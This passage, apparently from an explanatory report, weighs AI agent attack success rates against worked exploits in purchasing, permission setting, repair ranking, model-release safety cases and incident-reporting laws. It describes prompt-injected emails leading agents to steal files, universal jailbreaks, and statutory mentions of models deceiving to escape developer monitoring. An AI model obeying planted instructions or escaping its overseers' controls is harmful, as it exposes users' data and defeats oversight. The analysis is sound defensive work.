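The forecast and the costs are guesses, but they don't have to be very accurate. If everything else stays the same, A is cheaper if a severe success costs more than about $167,000. At $1 million per success, A is cheaper if at least 17 of the 10,000 attempts are severe. A also remains cheaper if its success rate for severe attacks is as high as about 0.17%, so the tester only has to rule out higher rates. By the rule of three, that takes about 1,800 severe attacks without a success, whereas confirming the 0.01% rate would take about 30,000.

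The choice also depends on things the tester didn't measure. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a medical treatment with a higher survival rate may still be worse if it has serious side effects. Similarly, an agent that resists attacks may be too expensive or bad at handling email. Even comparing success rates requires using the same attacker, goals and judge for both products.

An exploit report showing that severe attacks on product A are possible would add little to this forecast, because the test results already show that they are possible on both products.

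### When attackers change their plans

The forecast holds only if attackers keep using 99% of their attempts to send junk mail. If they find that stealing files pays better and put all 10,000 attempts into it, the company should expect one success against A, costing $1 million, or twenty against B, costing $20 million. Both figures are far above the forecast, but A is still the better choice.

Then someone publishes an exploit that steals files from A 90% of the time. The 0.01% may have been an accurate average for the tester's attacks, but attackers can now use this exploit instead. If they used it in all 10,000 attempts, about 9,000 would succeed.

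| Scenario | Expected loss with A | Expected loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | $59,500 | $217,820 |
| All attempts severe | $1 million | $20 million |
| All attempts severe, with the exploit for A | $9 billion | $20 million |

The $9 billion isn't realistic, because no company could lose the same files 9,000 times. But a single use of the exploit has an expected cost of $900,000, about four times what the company had expected to lose with B in a year.

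### Expected loss or worst case?

Under an expected-loss rule, the company multiplies the loss in each scenario by its probability, adds up the results for each product and buys the one with the lower total. Under a worst-case rule, the company ignores the probabilities, finds the largest loss each product could cause in any scenario the company takes seriously, and buys the product for which that loss is smaller.

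Both rules favoured A before the exploit appeared. The worst-case rule now favours B, and the expected-loss rule could favour either product, depending on how likely someone is to use the exploit before A's vendor blocks it. If the original forecast otherwise holds, A has an advantage of about $158,000 a year. A chance of more than about 18% that one attacker uses the exploit once would cancel that advantage.

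Expected loss is a good guide when there are many attempts, the company can absorb each loss, and it has records of how often attacks arrive, as with junk mail. It works badly when one loss would ruin the company, because a firm with $200,000 in the bank can't average a $1 million ransom over many years. It also works badly when attackers study a product before deciding what to do, because past frequencies are then a poor predictor of their next move.

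The worst-case rule is easier to defend when the harm is irreversible, anyone can copy the attack, and avoiding the harm requires little sacrifice. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which scenarios to take seriously. Nobody has published an exploit for B, but perhaps nobody has looked as hard. If the company adds an undiscovered exploit for B to its list, the two products have equally bad worst cases and the rule gives no reason to prefer either one. Applied strictly, the rule might exclude every agent, since participants in the 2026 Gray Swan competition broke all thirteen models.

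The exploit alone would not persuade me to switch to B. The company should first ask A's vendor for a fix and have someone test that fix against new versions of the attack. Meanwhile, the company can stop the agent from sending files to outsiders.

### Limiting an agent's permissions

To set permissions, the company needs to know the worst an attacker could do with an agent that obeyed every planted instruction. An exploit report helps because it traces the steps of one attack, from the attacker's message to the harm, and the company can try to block it at any of them. The company can also list the agent's tools and ask what an outsider could do with each.

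CAISI's hijacking tests show how much an agent's access determines what an attacker can make it do. To test whether an attacker could make the agent download and run a malicious program, the testers first had to give it command-line access to a simulated user's computer. That attack would be impossible against an agent that can't run programs. An email agent rarely needs to run them, so removing that ability makes it only slightly less useful.

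A low average success rate is a bad reason to grant an agent more permissions, because the rate doesn't limit how much harm one successful attack can do. The rate may also come from a test in which the agent had fewer tools. Withdrawing every permission that appears in an exploit report is also a mistake, because it could leave employees with an agent that can't do its job.

Rates become useful when the company considers a partial restriction, such as requiring an employee to approve every attachment. If product A sends 5,000 attachments a year and each approval takes 50 cents' worth of time, the checks cost $2,500 a year. The original forecast was $10,000 in severe losses, so the checks pay for themselves if employees catch at least a quarter of the thefts. After the exploit becomes public, the checks would be worth the money even if employees caught a much smaller share. This assumes that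 employees read what they approve, which the company should test.

### Ranking repairs

An engineer with limited time needs to know how much harm each repair would prevent and how long it would take. A's engineers would start with junk mail if they looked only at the average success rate. Halving the nuisance rate would lower A's average from 2.5% to about 1.25% and save the company $24,750 a year. Stopping every severe attack would lower the average by only 0.005 percentage points and, under the original forecast, save $10,000. Junk mail should therefore come first if both repairs take the same work. Once attackers turn to stealing files, however, stopping the severe attacks saves $1 million or more.

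The published exploit should move to the top of the list, even if blocking it makes no visible difference to the average attack success rate. Engineers can also examine its text to find out whether the mail filter missed it, the model followed it or the agent had a permission it didn't need, which a success rate doesn't show.

Engineers who work only from exploits risk repairing whichever one received the most attention. They may also block one attack text without fixing the underlying flaw, as seems to have happened after EchoLeak. They can detect this by writing new variations of the exploit, keeping them out of the repair work and measuring their success rate against the repaired agent. If half of the variations succeed, the flaw is still there. Security teams' severity scores can help sort a long list of repairs, but the engineers still have to estimate how likely each attack is in their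 own product.

### Releasing a model

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate how much harm the release would add. If the model could help someone build a weapon, a jailbreak success rate doesn't measure that harm directly, because a successful jailbreak is only one step towards a weapon. One universal jailbreak disproves the claim that the safeguards stop every misuser, but the added harm also depends on how many people would use the jailbreak and what they could achieve with it.

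*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that red teaming can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk requires more research. The paper recommends that developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. It also recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because real attackers may put in much more effort.

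In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through an argument that a hypothetical developer's AI assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected harm. To prevent misuse, the developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans accounts and pays for reports of jailbreaks.

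A red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes, grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Banning testers would interrupt the experiment, so whenever the system would have banned one, the developer instead adds the time it takes to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

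The developer then uses an "uplift model" to turn that time into an estimate of harm:

risk per year = a × D × average of p(T)

Here a is the expected number of attempts to cause large-scale harm each year, D is the expected damage if one succeeds, T is how long a person keeps trying, and p(T) is the chance of success after that time. The average is over everyone who tries. Safeguards make people spend longer to reach the same chance of success:

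p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a person makes per day without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards.

Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and without safeguards each needs 60 requests over 30 days for a 10% chance of success. If half of them would persist that long, the developer should expect one success a year. Now suppose evading the safeguards takes another 60 days. If only one person in twenty would persist for 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year. This calculation ignores earlier successes and any gain from continuing past the 30 or 90 days. The developer then multiplies the expected number of successes by D and subtracts the harm that people would cause if it had not released the assistant.

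Clymer and colleagues also simulate the worst case for the safeguards, a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes them useless. In their example, the estimated risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because people need time to use the new answers. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so the simulated risk stays below the limit. This is a sensible way to include an exploit in an expected-loss argument, because the developer only has to claim that it can react before a jailbreak does too much harm, not that none exists.

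The argument depends on estimates from what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and many of its inputs are expert judgments. The three-month figure comes from example settings, so a real developer can't reuse it. The model also covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so it doesn't apply to well-funded groups. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, which suggests the simulated worst case is fairly ordinary. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore show that it can detect a jailbreak and respond within the month.

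That kind of response would be too slow for the email agent. Someone planning a biological attack may need months of help, but a planted email can make an agent send out a file in seconds. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms as an open problem. Against such harms, the developer has to rely more on limiting the agent's permissions in advance.

### What current rules respond to

Lawmakers need a legal trigger that a company can recognise and an outsider can check. A limit on the attack success rate would be easy to evade, because a developer required to stay below 1% could add hundreds of weak attacks to its test. A duty to report every successful attack would produce too many reports, since a single public competition can yield thousands of such attacks.

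California avoided both problems by requiring reports mainly after serious harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There are four kinds of incident:

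- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

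Under this definition, an event that causes no actual harm is a reportable incident only if it involves deception by the model. If a red team finds a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons and nobody uses it, the developer has no incident to report. The $1 million theft from the email agent wouldn't count either.

The California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, but it doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum cost of attack. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A worked exploit could therefore become evidence against a developer that had called its safeguards unbreakable, particularly if the developer already knew about the exploit.

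The public will learn little from individual incident reports, because Cal OES can't release them in response to public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets. Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law requires each report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

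New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four kinds of incident. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts this with California's 15-day limit.

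An earlier version of the act would have covered more exploits. In that version, the New York State Senate defined a safety incident as any of several events, including the critical failure of a technical control, that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A jailbreak that defeated every safeguard against weapons requests might have met that definition before anyone was hurt. The later, narrower definition spares the state many disputed reports, but the state may hear about a dangerous jailbreak only after someone has used it.

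The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places more emphasis on testing. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting expected 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

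Developers who sign the code must test their safeguards under attack, including by jailbreaking, and the attacks must match the abilities of the misusers they are worried about. They must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, then leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something. The code doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. It comes closest to specifying an attacker in its rules on protecting model weights from theft, which cover outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

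The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also covers evidence that a percentage leaves out. Developers promise to give the EU's AI Office all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and any case that materially affects how someone would understand the risk. The random samples let officials check the kinds of results behind an average, and the added cases might show them a rare and severe failure. This is a better reporting rule than California's or New York's, though five samples would almost never include a failure that occurs once in a thousand tries.

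Signatories must update their report to the AI Office if they have reason to think that their argument for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A newly discovered universal jailbreak could therefore require an update before it causes harm. After a serious incident, developers have two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. They must later analyse the cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed.

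### Should rates or exploits carry more weight?

The best argument for rates is that they can reveal gradual improvement. If testers break every version of a product, a list of exploits will make the versions look equally bad, even if the newest takes a hundred times as many attempts to break. CAISI argues for shared public tests and has released its own improvements to AgentDojo. Such tests let a developer compare two defences under the same conditions and put its effort where the expected loss is highest. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of careless comparisons, still want to improve the measurements rather than abandon them.

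Those who defend worked exploits as evidence argue that a designer may not know what to measure until someone finds an unexpected way to break the system. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming began largely as a way to make such discoveries and only later became a common source of attack success rates. Rando and colleagues also defend demonstrations of attacks on real products. Exploits can change designs too. For example, the pattern Willison saw across a dozen products suggests that an agent with access to both private data and strangers' emails shouldn't be able to send data out.

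Exploits are also the right evidence against a vendor that promises too much, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their attacks on twelve published defences. But if a vendor claims only to stop 99% of a specified set of attacks, a single exploit doesn't refute the claim. A critic has to repeat the test or show that the set leaves out attacks customers will face.
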